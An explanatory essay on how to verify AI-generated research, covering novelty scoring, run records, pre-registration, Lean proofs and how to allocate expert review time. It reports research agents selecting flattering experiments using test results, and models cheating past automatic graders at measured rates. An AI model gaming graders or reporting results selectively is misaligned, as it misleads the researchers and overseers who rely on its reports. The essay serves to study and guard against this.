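The novelty score is crude. For each keyword in a paper, the tool divides 1 by the number of papers in the collection that use it, and then takes the average. Suppose a paper has four keywords, which appear in 20, 10, 1 and 1 papers:

(1/20 + 1/10 + 1 + 1) / 4 ≈ 0.54.

Almost all of this comes from the two keywords that no other paper uses. A misspelled keyword would have the same effect, and so would a method human researchers have known for 40 years, if FARS had used it only once.

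The link between faults and low scores is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both come from the same AI reviewer. If that reviewer is biased against short sections on related work, it will list them as faults and give those papers lower scores, and they will appear in the chart as a sign of bad research. Pal and Mueller warn that errors in AI-written papers and AI-written reviews may compound.

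They have evaluated the tool only through this case study, and no experts in the papers' fields have tested it. A proper test would have specialists read all 103 papers and list the serious faults. A second group of specialists could then spend a fixed number of hours looking for those faults, with half the group using the tool and half reading papers in random order. The tool is a convenient way to browse AI-written reviews, but nobody will know whether it leads people to the worst papers until someone runs such a test.

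### What reviewers need to see

People who knew the subject and could see how the work was done have caught serious errors by agents. The researchers who graded the two papers in Kirgis and colleagues' test had spent months on the same questions. Epoch AI's staff could compare the agents' write-ups with the training runs, so they noticed that one write-up left out deliberate reruns.

Reviewers often lack this evidence. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) call the difference between what agents can produce and what outsiders can check the "verification gap". They examined the public record of 24 research systems, mostly in computing and AI. Twenty (83%) had released their code, but only nine (38%) had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Only nine reported any method for checking that their results were new.

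Nine of the systems ran in a closed loop, using each round's results to decide what to do next. In seven, the loop consisted of mechanical reruns, and in another the developers claimed to validate results but offered no outside check. Only CAMEO, a materials system that predates language-model agents and took physical measurements, had external validation inside the loop. The sample is small, and two people classifying the same systems agreed less often about novelty checks than about released files, so the second 38% is only a rough guide.

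In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much difference the missing records make. Undark described the impossibly high accuracy scores from this study. The researchers invented a task that no model could have memorised, in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes. They gave two open-source research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, opportunities to commit four faults: choosing easy tests, looking at test data during training, choosing flattering measures and reporting only the best results.

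Neither agent looked at the test data during training, and Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either agent chose measures to make its results look better. But both agents selected the experiments to report with an internal score that took test results into account. They favoured experiments that did well on the test even when the same method had done badly in training or validation.

Such selection is almost invisible in a finished paper. Suppose an agent tests 20 methods on 1,000 examples each, and every method has a true accuracy of 70%. Luck will typically move each result up or down by about 1.4 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 72.7% on average. A paper that reports only this method will seem to describe an improvement, and readers will need the log to see the other 19 results.

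Luo and colleagues then had a language model judge whether papers contained such faults. It was right 51% of the time with only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Shah's proposal that journals audit logs and code is based on that difference. The model was from 2025, and a newer one might do better, but no auditor, human or AI, can find a discarded experiment in a paper that doesn't mention it. For faults of this kind, approval based on the paper alone is therefore largely a formality.

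Organisations could test whether their reviews have become a formality by planting 20 papers with known faults among 400 real ones and counting how many the reviewers reject. If they reject 15, the review is useful, but if they reject two, requiring more signatures won't help, and the reviewers probably need more time or better records. The organisers would have to plant subtle faults as well as obvious ones, and remove the planted papers before anyone cites them.

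### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

An automatic grader can check every result, but some agents learn to pass its checks without doing the task. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published data on how often models cheated this way across 25 test scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

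Gray Swan says "the rate to aim for is very close to 0%", as quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, because agents get many chances to cheat in ordinary work. Small rates matter even more in research, where honest successes are rare. If agents honestly solve a share *s* of their problems and cheat past the grader on a share *c*, the share of accepted results that are false is

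c / (c + s).

OpenAI's agents solved about 9% of the problems it gave them. At that solve rate, a cheating rate of 0.8% would make 8% of accepted results false. Cheating rates of 4.1% and 62.8% would raise that share to 31% and 87%. These figures are only illustrative, because Gray Swan's scenarios are not open research problems and a good grader would catch some of the cheating. But they do show that a grader's pass rate means little unless somebody also knows how often agents can fool the grader.

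### Five safeguards and what they miss

| Safeguard | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Computing, and expert time to check the statement | A wrongly translated question, errors in the written paper, lack of importance |
| Complete run records | Storage, and time to search them | Poor questions, and work done outside the recorded system |
| Pre-registration | Little per hypothesis, but someone independent must keep the register | Bad data or code, and discoveries nobody planned |
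| Review by a different model | Computing | Mistakes both models make |
| Expert reading of a sample | Many hours per result | Faults in results outside the sample |

Formal proof in Lean is the strongest of these checks where it applies, but it checks only the formal version of an argument. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and they asked for a Lean version. The model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid Lean proof of the theorem, which was true even though the written proof was wrong.

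Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In one estimate, the paper assumes control of four more derivatives of a function than it obtains for the result. The Lean version assumes five more, so it proves something weaker. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the written proof is wrong. Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Mathematicians can therefore use the theorem, but they have to check any step they reuse from the paper separately.

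The formal statement needs its own check, which can be quick. One of October's most important results, a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, has a 199-page written proof, but its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function. A number theorist could compare those lines with the original question in minutes. Other statements rely on long chains of new definitions, any of which could be wrong.

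**Run records.** Complete records would expose most selective reporting. Computers already create them, but it is hard to get developers to publish them. OpenAI released the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of its results. Full records may reveal trade secrets or users' unpublished work, so an independent auditor may have to read some of them in confidence. The list of commands an agent ran is more useful than the agent's own account of its reasoning, which may be incomplete.

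If agents had to pre-register each hypothesis and its test, readers could see how many tests an agent ran before reporting a finding. After 1,000 tests, they could demand a false-positive rate of, for example, 0.005% per test instead of the usual 5%. But an agent could run an experiment first and register the hypothesis ten minutes later. To prevent this, an independent organisation could hold back part of the data until the agent has registered its prediction.

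Pre-registration works better for confirming a finding than for searching for one. Nobody could have pre-registered a prediction of the repeats that Anthropic's agent noticed in viral DNA, but the team could pre-register what it expects to happen when it deletes them.

**A different model** can inexpensively find arithmetic mistakes and claims that go beyond the data, as Fujimura's reviewer did. It is less reliable on work near or beyond its own ability. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked GPT-5.6 Sol about OpenAI's October papers, and its response described at least one high-profile result as "a serious hallucination", according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). An older model could easily reject a correct proof that it can't follow, so its objection is a reason to check the page in question but not enough reason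 to discard the paper.

A model can also find errors when an expert tells it where to look. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to compare one lemma with its Lean version, and it found the missing derivative in under four minutes. The model came from the company whose proof it was checking, so the checker doesn't always need to come from a different developer. But even another developer's model may miss errors that come from shared training data.

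**Expert reading.** Experts can judge things the other safeguards can't, such as whether a result matters and whether its method could be useful elsewhere, but they are also the scarcest resource. OpenAI has a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, and is withholding it while a committee of five physicists checks whether it is correct. That seems reasonable for a Millennium problem, but no field has five specialists to spare for each of several hundred results.

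Developers could reduce the checking load by changing the order in which they publish papers. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have first announced the papers that had Lean proofs. The company could have released the others in batches as it formalised them, though this would have delayed some correct results.

### Dividing 600 expert hours among 370 results

The numbers in this example are invented, but their proportions resemble those in OpenAI's release. A mathematical society receives 370 AI-made results, of which 155 have Lean proofs and 215 don't. It can pay for 600 hours of experts' time. Reading one long proof properly takes 40 hours, so reading all 215 would take 8,600 hours, more than four years of full-time work for one person.

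The society can compare checks by how many bad results each hour of work is likely to catch:

value per hour = (chance of a fault × chance of finding it × results affected) / hours.

Suppose 3% of the Lean statements don't match the original question, and an expert can always tell in an hour. That check has a value of 0.03 per hour. For results without a Lean proof, suppose the chance of a serious error is 10% and a full 40-hour reading always finds it. If no other result depends on the paper, the reading has a value of 0.10 / 40, or 0.0025 per hour. If 12 others depend on it, an error affects 13 results and the value rises to 0.0325. For a paper with no dependents, a four-hour check of the main steps that finds half of the errors has a value of 0.0125, five times that of a full reading.

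If five of the results without Lean proofs each support a dozen others, the society might divide its time like this:

| Check | Results | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the Lean statement with the original question | 155 | 1 | 155 |
| Read in full the results that many others rely on | 5 | 40 | 200 |
| Check the main steps of a random sample of the rest | 45 | 4 | 180 |
| Follow up suspected errors | As needed | Varies | 65 |

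The sample should be random because experts also use it to estimate how many of the papers nobody reads contain errors. They couldn't make even a rough estimate if they chose the papers that interested them most. If they find errors in two of the 45 papers, the same check would find errors in about 4% of the 210 isolated papers. The check catches only half of serious errors, so the best estimate is that 9%, or about 19 papers, contain one. Because the sample is so small, the true number could be anywhere from two to more than 60.

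The formula treats all results as equally important, which they aren't. If engineers plan to use a theorem, the society could give it ten times the weight of a curiosity and read it in full even if no other paper cites it. A program can count citations within the collection, but people have to set the weights. The society should publish them so that others can object.

Even after 600 hours, 165 of the 370 results would have had no check. Some of these may be among the most useful, so the society should label them clearly rather than delete them. OpenAI already records corrections to its papers as new versions and keeps the old ones public, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The page that holds those versions could also list who has checked each paper, which parts they read and how long they spent. Anyone planning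 to build on an unchecked result would then know to pay for the 40 hours of checking first.
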